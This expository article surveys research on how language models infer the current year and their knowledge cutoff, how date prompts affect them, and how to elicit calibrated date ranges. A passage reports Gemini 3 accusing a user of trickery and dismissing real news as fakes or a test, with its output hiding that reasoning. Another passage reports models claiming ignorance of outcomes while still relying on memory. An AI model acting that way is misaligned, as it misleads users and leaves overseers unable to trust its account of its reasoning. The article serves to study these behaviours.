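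| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | 2021 | January 2023 |
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | 2023 | January 2024 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | 2024 | January 2029 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | December 2023 | 2022 | April 2023 |

The year is too early for eight models, exact for four and too late for one, and the mean absolute error is 0.85 years. Measuring in whole years exaggerates some of these errors. For example, OLMo 7B's data ended in early 2023, so a switch at 2022 counts as a full year early, even though people had had only weeks to write about 2022 in the past tense. Measured by month, eight models are early and five are late, and the median is only two months early. The 13 models are also not independent, because the five with data to 2020 share a training set, and the three Llama models come from one developer and gave identical results. So the test shows at most a mild tendency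 to place the present too early.

The switch from past to later tenses also appeared with other openings, and in sentences where the verb comes before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2019". The models did much worse on factual questions. Base OLMo 2 models, whose data ended in 2023, continued "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there" mostly in the past tense, although those games took place in 2026. The researchers also asked for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the Summer Olympics or the Nobel Peace Prize. The base models gave an answer that was current in 2023 only 4 percent of the time and an older one 81 percent of the time. Old pages still describe past Olympics as the most recent, which may be why a model can treat 2023 as the present when it chooses a verb and still name a much earlier host city.

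OLMo 2's training data is public, so the researchers could search it for the source of the model's preferred tenses. Pre-training had two stages, a large one on general web text and a smaller one on more carefully selected text. In samples from both, they counted how often each year appeared with each verb and applied the same rule to the counts.

| Where the year comes from | First stage | Second stage |
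|---|---|---|
| Counts of the exact phrase "In [year] there" plus a verb | 2020 | 2024 |
| Counts of a year and a verb in the same sentence | 2017 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |

In both models, the associative year shifted forward by two years when the text changed and stayed roughly constant within each stage and through post-training. The models' verb probabilities also followed the counts more closely than a baseline that ignored the year did. This is good evidence that the associative year comes from pre-training text, though the match is looser for the first stage.

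### The year a model names

For the declarative year, the researchers used ten prompts, such as "Today, the year is", and averaged the years that the model gave.

| OLMo 2 model | Average year named | Spread between prompts (standard deviation) | Probability of the year named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, after the first stage | 2015 | 2.3 years | 4% |
| 1B, after the second stage | 2011 | 15.0 years | 6% |
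| 7B, after the first stage | 2016 | 3.7 years | 5% |
| 7B, after the second stage | 2016 | 3.8 years | 6% |
| 1B, after fine-tuning | 2023 | 0 | 60% |
| 7B, after fine-tuning | 2023 | 0 | 53% |

Before post-training, the 1B model switched tense at 2023 but named years that averaged 2011. A base model continues documents, and a page that contains "Today, the year is" could be a blog post from 2009 or a story set in 1985, so little in the prompt suggests that the page dates from the end of the training data. After supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training, taught the 1B model to answer as an assistant, it named 2023 for every prompt.

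A model may not apply a current year unless the question calls for one. In *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, models including GPT-4o answered "Yes" to the title question and also to whether any mammoths were still alive in December. Most people would take "December" to mean the most recent one. The post includes little systematic testing, so it shows that this happens but not how often.

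### Removing and shifting the years

Fine-tuning could fix the declarative year by teaching the model to answer questions, by showing it examples full of recent dates, or both. To separate these effects, van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning of the base OLMo 2 1B model on altered data.

In one version of the experiment, the fine-tuning data excluded every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76 percent of the data and no years. The resulting model answered 2021 for nine of the ten prompts and gave no year for the other. A control model fine-tuned on the full data answered 2023. Practice at answering questions was therefore enough to make the model consistent, but without dates in the examples its answer was two years too early. It also gave its answer a lower average probability, 19 percent compared with 48 percent for the control.

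In eight other versions they kept all the examples but moved every year by a fixed amount.

| Years in the fine-tuning data moved by | Expected year | Year named | Associative current year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −35 | 1988 | 1988 | 2020 |
| −18 | 2005 | 2005 | 2020 |
| −15 | 2008 | 2008 | 2020 |
| −6 | 2017 | 2017 | 2020 |
| +6 | 2029 | 2030 | 2029 |
| +18 | 2041 | 2041 | 2040 |
| +35 | 2058 | 2058 | 2050 |
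| +200 | 2223 | 2223 | 2022 |

The year the model named moved by the full amount in seven of the eight cases and was one year off in the other. Only the numbers in the fine-tuning data changed, so changing them caused the shift.

The paper concludes that such fine-tuning fails to shift the associative year, which matched the target in only one of the eight models. But the result seems to depend on the direction of the shift. Moving the dates back had no visible effect, while moving them forward by 6, 18 or 35 years shifted the associative year most or all of the way to the target. A little fine-tuning is unlikely to outweigh the huge number of sentences like "In 2012 there were" in pre-training text, which contains far fewer sentences about 2035. However, the models moved forward by 18 and 35 years did worst of the eight on a measure that compares the verb probabilities for all years with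 the ideal pattern.

### Different pathways inside the model

Van Adrichem and colleagues then looked inside OLMo 2 7B to see how it arrives at each year. A model processes each token through a stack of layers, each of which produces numbers called activations. The researchers ran the model on pairs of prompts such as "In 1850, there" and "In 3100, there". They copied one small component of the activations at the year from one run into the other and checked whether the tense of the model's next verb changed to match. They found a component in layers 4 to 22 that controlled the tense.

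Several checks suggest that this component concerns years. Copying a random component instead produced the right verb in only 14 percent of pairs, the same share in which the verb didn't need to change. Copying it from phrases with no number, such as "In summary there", also mostly failed. Copying it from sums that contained a number like 1789 worked more than 90 percent of the time in some early layers but rarely in the last ones. The early layers apparently respond to any number that looks like a year, while later layers respond only to numbers used as years.

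The researchers also switched off parts of the model by setting the output of five layers at a time to zero at a single token. Switching off early layers at the year, or later layers at the end of the prompt, had a large effect on verb tense. The researchers compare this to how models recall facts about a person or place, with the year as the subject and "past" as something the model has learned about it. For prompts such as "What is the current year?" and "Current year:", the parts that mattered changed with the wording, and the most important token was often the first one, whatever it was.

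The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the researchers tried the copying method only on verb tense and could have missed a similar component for the year the model names. Direct edits to the 1B model's weights provide better evidence. When the researchers edited the model's links between years and tenses, the associative year landed within six years of each of the eight targets, which ranged from 1988 to 2223, while the model still named 2022 or 2023. When they edited the year the model names, that year matched all eight targets exactly, but the associative year stayed between 2020 and 2023. Stating a year in the prompt also changes the named year much more easily than the tense.

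### Text that nobody has written yet

Publication lag is one explanation for why models estimate their cutoffs too early. When a developer stops collecting text, people have written only part of what they will eventually write about the latest months, so the data can seem to end sooner than it does.

Suppose the events of each month eventually inspire 1,000 web pages, and a fifth of the pages still to come appear in each month, starting with the month itself:

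pages so far = 1,000 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ), where n is the number of months of writing

| Month of the events | Months of writing by the end of June 2025 | Pages so far |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 13 | 945 |
| December 2024 | 7 | 790 |
| March 2025 | 4 | 590 |
| April 2025 | 3 | 488 |
| May 2025 | 2 | 360 |
| June 2025 | 1 | 200 |

If Larch needs about 500 pages to answer questions about a month reliably, its knowledge will seem to end in March 2025, three months before its data does. But Larch gives April 2024 as its cutoff, and its knowledge would seem to end that early only if it needed more than 956 of the 1,000 pages. The lag can easily explain an error of a few months, but an error of a year or more requires a very high threshold or events that people keep writing about for years.

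The explanation also leaves out how a model would learn to report an early cutoff. Thin coverage of recent months can make a model's knowledge run out early, but nothing in pre-training obviously teaches it to compare how much of its training data covers each month and report a cutoff on that basis.

Verb tense doesn't have this problem, because the probabilities depend directly on the text. Suppose people write 240 sentences like "In 2024 there will be" about each year before it ends, and 200 like "In 2024 there were" in every year afterward. By the end of June 2025, there are 300 past-tense sentences about 2023 but only 100 about 2024. A model that reproduces these proportions favors the past tense for 2023 and the future tense for 2024, although 2024 ended six months earlier.

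The counts from OLMo 2's data only partly fit this. In the first-stage text, they switch to later tenses three to six years before the model's cutoff. In the second-stage text, they switch in the cutoff year or the year after, so a different selection of text can apparently remove the lag. Old pages in web crawls, which Ai2's *Knowledge cutoffs* also discusses, would make the data seem to end early too. The counts can't separate this effect from a delay in writing.

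### Evidence that the last stretch is thin

*Knowledge cutoff*, an undated page by the software company Taskade, attributes early self-reports to publication lag. It states that models usually estimate their cutoff too early because their training data covers the last months most thinly, but it offers no test. Research papers have examined parts of this argument.

In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) collected about 20,000 questions whose answers had changed repeatedly since 2000 and asked models to answer them without mentioning a year. Llama 2's training data ran to September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts of 2019. They then fine-tuned it on answers that were correct for a single year. They tried six different years, and 2019 again gave the best results. They believe that the training text contains too little about later years, but they left checking this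 to future work.

Thin coverage of recent years in the training data can explain only part of why models give outdated answers. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on the answers for 2022 raised its score for that year from 17.2 to 27.9 out of 100, on questions that were not in the fine-tuning data. The score measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. Llama 2 must therefore have already learned many recent answers that it didn't give by default. Older text seems to have had more influence on its default answers.

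In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call a model's over-reliance on older material "nostalgia bias". For each of 30 models, they compared accuracy on forecasting-site questions that closed in the 20 months before the model's release with accuracy on older ones. The table counts the models with a statistically significant difference.

| Older questions closed | More accurate on older | No significant difference | More accurate on recent |
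|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 40 months before release | 13 | 15 | 2 |
| 40 to 60 months before release | 17 | 12 | 1 |
| 60 to 80 months before release | 21 | 9 | 0 |

At the 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce four or five significant results in each direction among these 90 comparisons. Chance could therefore explain the three results that favor recent questions, but not the 51 that favor older ones.

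However, Zhu and colleagues treat the release date as the cutoff. Llama 2 came out in July 2023 with data to September 2022, so about half of its "recent" questions closed after its data ended. Its lower accuracy on those questions can be explained by missing data rather than bias. Missing data can't explain why the advantage of older questions became more common further back, because all three comparisons use the same recent questions. Publication lag doesn't explain it well either, since most of what people write about an event usually appears within three or four years. The oldest questions may have been easier.

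Models trained only on old books and newspapers allow a cleaner check, because their pre-training data contains no chatbot text and no modern web crawl. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested such models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and measured how hard each event was to predict. Events became harder to predict starting shortly before or after each model's cutoff. Llama 3.1 8B, tested for comparison, showed no such rise in difficulty. Thin coverage of the last years before a cutoff would produce a rise that begins before it, but the models weren't asked what year it was or where their knowledge ended.

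Llama 3.1 8B's verb tense switches at April 2023, and its accuracy on news questions drops in March 2023, both well before its stated cutoff of December 2023. Thin coverage of the later months in the training data could cause both, but with only one model, the match may be chance.

### Answers copied from older chatbots

Publication lag is a poor explanation for GPT-OSS's self-reported cutoff of September 2021, which is 34 months before its stated one. Using the figures in the page example, lag could explain a gap that long only if a month had almost no effect on the model's estimate until more than 99.9 percent of that month's pages existed.

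September 2021 is the cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people posted many of its replies online, including statements of its knowledge cutoff. A model trained on these posts may repeat that date when asked for its own cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues suggest instead that OpenAI trained GPT-OSS to be very conservative about what it knows, or that the model is bad at assessing itself. Both explanations could account for an early date, but not for why it matches GPT-3.5's cutoff.

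In their data, eight models from five developers, not counting GPT-3.5 itself, gave their cutoff as September 2021, October 2021 or just 2021. Yet the last drop in their accuracy on news questions came anywhere from January 2023 to June 2024. If publication lag explained their answers, models with later data should give later dates, so such similar answers suggest copying. This argument is weaker than it looks, because these models were selected for answering 2021, and many models with later data did give later dates. But copying would also produce later dates, since later training text includes replies from later chatbots such as GPT-4o, which gives October 2023.

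Nobody seems to have tested the copying explanation by removing these statements from a model's training data. The explanation also can't account for Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, whose associative year was a year early even though their training data ended two years before ChatGPT existed.

### Dates in the post-training data

The year-shifting experiment gives this explanation stronger causal support than the other two have, but only for the current year. Van Adrichem and colleagues didn't ask the models for their cutoff. A model might learn its cutoff from a few examples that state it, while it picks up the current year from dates scattered through thousands of conversations.

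Fine-tuning data can shift a model's default year even when the data isn't about time. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on ordinary questions from the Natural Questions dataset, its answers moved toward the facts of 2017. They suspect this is because much of the dataset's information dates from around then. A developer that reuses an old dataset could therefore make a new model seem older.

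Recent examples in post-training data, such as the later user ratings that Paleka and colleagues mention, should instead make a model report a later cutoff. Publication lag can only make a reported cutoff too early, but dates in post-training data could also make it too late. Recent examples should have led GPT-OSS, released in August 2025, to give a date well after 2021, unless they included replies written by older models. In that case, GPT-OSS would have copied the date during post-training instead of pre-training.

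### How to separate the explanations

The most direct experiment would be to train several copies of a small open model such as OLMo 2 1B, change one part of the data for each, and ask every copy for its cutoff and the current year. The table shows how the reported cutoff should change under each explanation.

| Change to the training data | Publication lag | Copied self-descriptions | Post-training dates |
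|---|---|---|---|
| Drop pages about earlier months until every month has equal coverage | Later | No change | No change |
| Remove chatbots' statements about themselves from both stages of training | No change | Later, or scattered | Little change |
| Move the years in post-training examples forward by six, except in statements about cutoffs | No change | No change | About six years later |

The explanations don't exclude each other, so more than one change might have an effect. Balancing the coverage would be hardest, because a single page often discusses events from many months.

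An easier test could start from the model that named 2021 after fine-tuning on data without any years. That answer could reflect publication lag, because 2021 is two years before the model's data ends, or copying, because pre-training text from 2023 contains many chatbot replies that mention 2021. Researchers could apply the same fine-tuning to Pythia, whose data ends in September 2020 and so contains no ChatGPT replies. If Pythia consistently named 2018, the same two-year gap would have appeared without ChatGPT replies to copy. If it named 2020, the copying explanation would look stronger.

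## What happens when a model is told the date

A developer can change what a model gives as the current year, without retraining it, by stating the date in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a user's first message. This is easy and often works. But in late 2025, users of a new Google model found that it could be given the right date and still reason as if the date were made up.

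### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 just before its release and told it that the year was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model accused him of trickery. When Karpathy showed it recent articles and pictures, it insisted that they were AI-generated fakes. Karpathy had forgotten to turn on the search tool. Once he turned it on, the model accepted the date and apologized.

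Karpathy suspected that this early version had an outdated system prompt, in which case the model had only a user's word for the date. But one newsletter writer found that the released model had the correct date in its system prompt, 18 November 2025, and still reasoned that a text mentioning GPT-5 must be fiction. The edits it returned showed no sign of this reasoning. In February 2026, another user published several examples in which Gemini 3 had both the date and search results, but still treated real news in its reasoning as satire, a simulation or a test. In one of them, it then correctly named the head of the American Department of War.

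These reports show that a model can be given the correct date and still not reason from it. They can't show how often this happens, because people publish strange transcripts rather than ordinary ones. A developer might miss the problem, because a test that checked only the final answers in these cases would have found little wrong.

The model's doubts about the date are also somewhat reasonable. Its training text probably contained few real documents from late 2025 but many stories and forecasts set in that period. Researchers often give models false dates, as in most of the experiments below, so the prompt alone isn't enough to establish whether a date is true.

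Google has released newer Gemini models since then, but there appears to be no published comparison of how often their responses express doubt about the date. Developers commonly supply the date without the user's involvement. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 had access to the current date even when they left the system prompt empty, because OpenAI adds it on its own servers.

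### A year in the system prompt

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested how well stating the year in a prompt works by telling models "The current year is", followed by each year from 1900 to 2250. They then checked the declarative current year, which is the year a model names when asked, and the associative current year, which is the year at which its verbs switch from the past tense to the present or future.

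OLMo 2 1B named the stated year 50.7 percent of the time. A second version, which the researchers had fine-tuned with a year in the system prompt, did so 94.6 percent of the time and was off by less than half a year on average. But the fine-tuning barely improved verb tense, which matched the stated year in only 1.4 percent of cases for the first version and 1.7 percent for the second.

Other models gave mixed results.

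| Model | Names the stated year | Verb tense switches at the stated year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99% | 31% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 35% | 36% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53% |

One of the largest models did best on verb tense, but performance did not improve steadily with size. Qwen3.5 9B did far worse than the 2B version, and Gemma 3 27B did worse than the 4B version.

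The figure of 1.7 percent also makes the method look worse than it is for ordinary use. Most of the 351 targets are years like 1912 or 2190, which no developer would put in a prompt. In the two OLMo 2 1B models, the associative year never left the range from 2019 to 2030, so every success must fall within those 12 years:

0.017 × 351 ≈ 6 successes
6 ÷ 12 = 50 percent within the range, and none outside it

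If a model's training data ends in 2023, giving it a date two or three years later may also change the verb tenses it uses. If the tenses don't change, its answer may give the date as December 2026 and still say that the 2026 World Cup "will" take place.

A date in the prompt is most useful for calculations, such as someone's age. But if the date is December 2026, Larch, the invented model with training data to June 2025, still can't name the winner of an election held that autumn. At best, it can infer that the election took place after its data ended, which requires its cutoff as well as the current date. Larch's data ended 18 months earlier, but because it reports its cutoff as April 2024, it would calculate a gap of 32 months. A developer can avoid this error by stating both the current date and the cutoff in the prompt, as Llama's template does.

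The date in the system prompt also has a small effect on how well models answer questions that don't depend on time. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave nine open models such questions and changed only the date, using every day of 2024. Between a model's worst and best dates, its score on multiple-choice tests differed by 2.5 percentage points on average and by as much as 6. On a set of math problems, the average difference was almost 8 points and the largest was 14.

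Comparing the best and worst of 366 days exaggerates the effect on a typical day. For Llama 3.1 8B on one test, the standard deviation across dates was only 0.78 percent of its average score, and rewording the system prompt caused the same amount of variation. No date was better for all models or all tests. The models were apparently reacting to the change in text, not to the date's meaning. If two models are tested on different days, though, a difference of a point or two between their scores may come from the date line.

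### Asking a model to forget

Researchers who study forecasting often give a model a past date, hoping it will answer as if later events had not happened. Qian and colleagues tested this on the dated financial facts in FinDendro, where each answer also indicates whether the model already knows the outcome. They first asked models to predict each value without giving a date, then told them to assume that today was the last day of the previous month and answer as they would on that date.

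| Model | Claims to know, no date | Claims to know, past date | Right, no date | Right, past date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1% | 76% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 0% | 41% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 4% | 43% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% | 46% | 44% | 43% |
| Qwen3 8B | 68% | 45% | 38% | 41% |

When GPT-5 was asked to answer as it would have on a past date, it almost stopped claiming to know the outcome, but its accuracy hardly changed. This isn't necessarily dishonest, because saying that it didn't know the outcome was part of the role it was asked to play. For months before its knowledge ended, GPT-5 presented 99 percent of its answers as predictions, and 82 percent of those were right, compared with 39 percent of its answers for later months. The 82 percent is hard to explain without memory, because the researchers had excluded numerical questions that could be answered with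 the previous month's value.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found the same with GPT-4o. They told it to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether American GDP growth would exceed 2.5 percent in each quarter. It was right for 97.6 percent of quarters before the imposed cutoff and 98.0 percent after it. Beyond its real cutoff of October 2023, it was right for only 40 percent, though that period can have included at most eight quarters.

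In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told models to answer as if they had an earlier cutoff and counted how often their answers changed to fit it. On average, three models changed their answers for 82.5 percent of plain facts, such as who was president, and for 70 percent of words whose meaning had changed, such as "TikTok" with a cutoff around 2010. They changed their answers for only 19.2 percent of questions about events affected by something that happened after the cutoff. For instance, a model told that its cutoff is 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it shouldn't know about the pandemic that delayed them to 2021.

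A model can score high on plain facts without forgetting anything. Someone who knows every American president can say from memory who held office in 2022, and a model can do the same. The Olympics question is harder because the model has to notice that the delay depends on something it isn't supposed to know. Models trained to reason before answering did much better on these questions. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer about 70 percent of the time and OpenAI's o3 about half the time, compared with about 14 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly. The reasoning models may be better at working out which facts to set aside, but they still have those facts.

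Better instructions help somewhat. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate the cutoff they had been told to assume, then recall a relevant fact with its year, in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* On the questions about knock-on effects, this raised GPT-4o's share of correct answers from 51 to 66 percent, while only asking it to think step by step lowered the share to 25 percent. Asai and colleagues suggest that long reasoning brings up the events the model should ignore. This need not contradict the good results for R1 and o3, whose developers had trained them to reason.

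On a separate test, the two recall steps raised Llama 3.3 70B's success rate from 72 to 89.5 percent. The test asked whether events such as a named battle had ever occurred, with a cutoff up to nine years before the event. But the right answer was "no" whenever there was a cutoff, so an instruction that made the model say "no" more often would raise the score even if the model ignored the dates. The percentages in this research also depend heavily on the setup. With the same basic instruction, GPT-4o changed its answer on 14 percent of the knock-on questions in the study by Gao and colleagues and on 57 percent of a selection of those questions in the later study.

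### How a date brings back its period

A date in the prompt can also cue a model's knowledge of that time. The clearest evidence comes from pairs of prompts that differ only in the date. In *Fake Date Tests*, a working paper from the Bank of Russia, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave models an interest rate of 3.0 percent, growth of 3.6 percent and inflation of 3.5 percent for the American economy, and asked for a forecast one year ahead. One prompt gave today's date as 15 May 2005, and the other as 15 February 2030. Both included an instruction to use no knowledge from after 15 May 2002.

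If a model followed that instruction, the two prompts should produce the same forecasts. The researchers compared 100 forecasts from each prompt for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025. All three models, Kimi K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, failed this test on forecasts of interest rates, inflation and growth.

The differences were most noticeable around the financial crisis and the pandemic. Given the figures for November 2008, the models treated them as the start of a recession when the prompt gave the real date, but put more emphasis on inflation when it gave the date as 2030. Given the figures for May 2021, they forecast higher growth with the real date because they identified a recovery from the pandemic. DeepSeek-V3.1 often gave a sensible explanation based only on the figures, so a reader who saw only one of its two forecasts would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

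To check whether the models were reacting to something odd about the year 2030, Eliseev and Seleznev set the cutoff at August 2025 and varied only the future date, up to 2035. In most cases the forecasts changed much less across these dates than they had between the real date and the fake one, although Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the season.

It is harder to say how much of the difference comes from knowledge of the future. Anyone making a forecast in November 2008 knew that there was a financial crisis. A model that uses this fact breaks an instruction to ignore everything after 2005, but it isn't using knowledge from after the forecast date. In a second test, the researchers moved the cutoff to the date of the forecast, so the models were allowed to use such background. The models failed again, but this time the background could explain the difference without any knowledge of later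 events. At least one answer clearly did use later knowledge. Qwen3, forecasting from August 2008, mentioned the collapse in oil prices at the end of that year.

Jia gave each real monthly snapshot of the economy a false date, five and a half years away from its own, and asked models which way the market would go. The models' pessimism tended to follow the false date rather than the data from real crisis months. In one check, they forecast a falling market 25 percentage points more often under dates from a crisis than under dates from calm years.

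This happened in all six models from 2026, four of the five from 2025 and none of the three from 2024 for which Jia could measure it. Newer models may therefore respond more strongly to a date, which would help when the date is true. But the evidence about the 2024 models is weak, because only one of the three did better than chance at recalling past markets.

### Dates attached to documents

Giving a model recent documents is the usual way to supply knowledge it lacks, but the dates on those documents can mislead it. A search tool may record both when a page was last edited and when the tool collected it. The collection date doesn't show how current the text is, since a tool can collect an old copy today.

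*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) gave models an older and a newer version of the same Wikipedia page. In one example, the older version listed the hockey player Jordan Harris with the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the newer one, from July 2025, listed him with the Boston Bruins. The question was about 16 July 2025, so the right answer was Boston. The researchers gave one version a collection date of 16 July and the other 17 July, then swapped those dates without changing the texts or the editing dates.

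Across 595 pages, five open models were 38 to 51 percentage points less accurate when the older version of a page had the collection date that matched the question. Qwen2.5 72B's accuracy fell from 77 to 28 percent. Most of the newly wrong answers were the outdated one. Telling the models not to choose by collection date barely helped. Swapping the collection dates had little effect when both were months after the date in the question, so the models seem to choose the version whose date matches or nearly matches the question.

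GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost at most about 2 points on a smaller set of pages, which may be the best sign that newer models handle dates better. Oh and colleagues couldn't tell whether this is because of the models themselves or because both always reason before answering. Qwen3.5 35B's loss fell from 30 points to 11 when it reasoned first, so reasoning probably explains part of the other two models' small losses.

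### Consequences for testing forecasts on past events

A backtest, in which a model "forecasts" past events, works only if the model doesn't know how they turned out, and a past date in the prompt can't ensure that. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that the problem goes deeper than weak instructions, because the score can't separate skill from memory. Suppose Larch gets 90 percent of its forecasts about 2024 right. If we assume that it is always right about outcomes it remembers, several combinations fit equally well:

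score = share remembered + share not remembered × skill
0.90 = 0 + 1 × 0.90
0.90 = 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.80
0.90 = 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50

Larch is an excellent forecaster in the first case but does no better than a coin toss on yes-or-no questions in the last. A lower score after an instruction to forget wouldn't show that Larch had forgotten anything, because it might only be imitating a forecaster who knows less.

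*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models that pretend not to know with models that really don't know, and found a 52 percent gap in performance across nine models and 477 forecasting questions. Asking models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect of what they knew, even when the written reasoning never mentioned a later event. Models built for reasoning were worse at pretending, although their reasoning looked better. This seems to conflict with R1's good results on the Olympics type of question, but those questions identify the fact to reconsider much more directly than an open forecast does.

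Hiding the date is not a reliable solution either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from transcripts of companies' earnings calls. GPT-4o still recognized every Apple call as Apple's and gave the right quarter and year for 93 percent of them.

Researchers can instead restrict a test to events after a model's knowledge ends, preferably with that date measured on the same kind of facts. Few such questions exist for a new model. With 20 questions, a score of 70 percent has a margin of error of about 20 points, too wide to separate a good forecaster from a mediocre one. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* proposes keeping the older questions and estimating how much memory raises the score, using human forecasts made at the time to adjust for each question's difficulty. The estimate must also account for the model's background knowledge going out of date after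 its cutoff.

Even a model with no memory of the outcomes can get hints from the test itself. Paleka and colleagues point out that when a search engine is limited to pages from before a certain date, later events still affect how it ranks them. One such search returned an article about how the Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The choice of questions can also leak information. If researchers write questions about 2025 from news reports, a company that closed in 2024 will rarely appear, so a question about a company suggests that it survived. Asking about events that haven't happened yet avoids both problems, but then the researchers have to wait for the answers.

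## Getting calibrated date estimates from a model

When nobody can look up a date, because no record is at hand or the question is about the model itself, a range such as "1979 to 1991" is more useful than a single year, as long as the model's ranges are well calibrated. In recent experiments, models' ranges contained the right answer much less often than the models' stated confidence implied. The experiments asked for other quantities, but their methods for scoring and correcting ranges also work for dates.

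### Five ways to ask

Suppose a user wants to know when a village library in Wales opened. The table shows five ways to get Larch, an invented model, to express its uncertainty. Its answers are also invented.

| Method | What Larch returns |
|---|---|
| Stated range | 1979 to 1991, with 90 percent confidence |
| Probabilities by period | 1970s 20%, 1980s 55%, 1990s 15%, any other time 10% |
| Quantiles | 5% chance that it opened before 1976, 25% before 1981, 50% before 1985, 75% before 1989, 95% before 1996 |
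| Repeated sampling | 1984, 1987, 1981, 1987 and 1992, in five separate attempts |
| Token probabilities | The probability of each possible next token after "The library opened in" |

Some of these methods are several years old. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) credits Kadavath and colleagues (2022) with using token probabilities and Tian and colleagues (2023) with asking models to state their confidence.

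In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared several ways of stating confidence, including two from Tian and colleagues. They tested four models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on three question sets without answer options. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, for one attempt and for five attempts combined.

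| What the model gives | One attempt | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Words such as "probably" | 25.4 | 14.6 |
| One answer with a confidence | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| Two answers, each with a confidence | 21.0 | 11.9 |
| Several answers and "none of the above", adding up to 100% | 14.1 | 8.6 |

Having the model spread 100 percent over several answers worked best on average, perhaps because the model has to compare them. For a date, the model should list the most likely years in a single reply, with a probability for each, and assign the rest to "some other year". *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models for a separate confidence in each of four answers, only one of which could be right. The confidences totaled well over 100 percent, and about 200 to 315 percent when the models treated the answers as their own. If a user asks "How likely is 1985?" and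 then "How likely is 1986?", the probabilities may need rescaling before they are usable.

Asking a model the same question several times and combining its answers usually improved calibration, but not when the model was already well calibrated. On one set of questions, GPT-5-mini was right about 95 percent of the time, and its confidence was off by 1 point. Combining five answers raised the gap to 11 points because a few stray answers lowered its confidence too far.

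Repeated sampling gives a date range based on the spread of the model's answers. A user could ask for the date 20 times, drop the earliest and latest answers, and treat the rest as a rough 90 percent range, though this won't detect an invented date that the model repeats every time.

Quantiles show more than a range does, because the dates given can be further apart on one side of the median. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models for either five quantiles of a statistic, such as the average weight of a group of patients, or a complete probability distribution, and the choice made no real difference to the quality of the estimates. Quantiles also reveal bias. In a well-calibrated set, a quarter of the true values fall below the 25 percent mark, but Renda and colleagues found more than a quarter there for every family of models, so the models tended to guess too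 high. The same bias in dates would place events later than they happened, which is called forward telescoping.

Using token probabilities requires no extra answers from the model, but many developers don't provide enough of them. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, could use them for only one of their three commercial models, GPT-4o mini. They asked for estimates to the nearest power of ten, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The model's stated 90 percent ranges contained the correct answer 63 percent of the time, and ranges built from its token probabilities contained it 85 percent of the time. However, the ranges built from token probabilities were so wide that they did worse on a score that also penalizes width.

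An exponent such as 13 fits in a single token, but some models split a year into two or more tokens, so you have to multiply the probabilities of the pieces. Once a model has written "so it must have been 1987" in its reasoning, the token probabilities for its final answer will put almost all the probability on 1987. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) also argues that token probabilities describe how likely a model is to give each reply, which may not match how likely the event itself is.

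### How often stated ranges contain the answer

Most recent tests ask models to state ranges. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for population statistics, such as the share of Americans who had ever smoked 100 cigarettes. Qin and Andriushchenko asked eleven models to forecast numbers, such as the size of the 2025 silver shortage, and let them search an archive of older news.

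| Study | Number of test questions | Confidence requested | Ranges that contained the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | 500 | 99% | About 65% on average |
| Hobor and colleagues | 400 | 95% | 9% to 44%, depending on the model and settings |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | 1,000 | 90% | 62% to 79%, depending on the model |

The very low figures from Hobor and colleagues may be partly due to wording. They asked for a "95% confidence interval", which in survey reports usually means the small error from sampling. A model that interpreted the phrase that way would give a range far too narrow to reflect its uncertainty. Date ranges are also ambiguous, because "1914 to 1918" could mean that an event happened sometime in those years or that it lasted from one to the other. It is safer to ask for the earliest and latest year in which the event could have begun.

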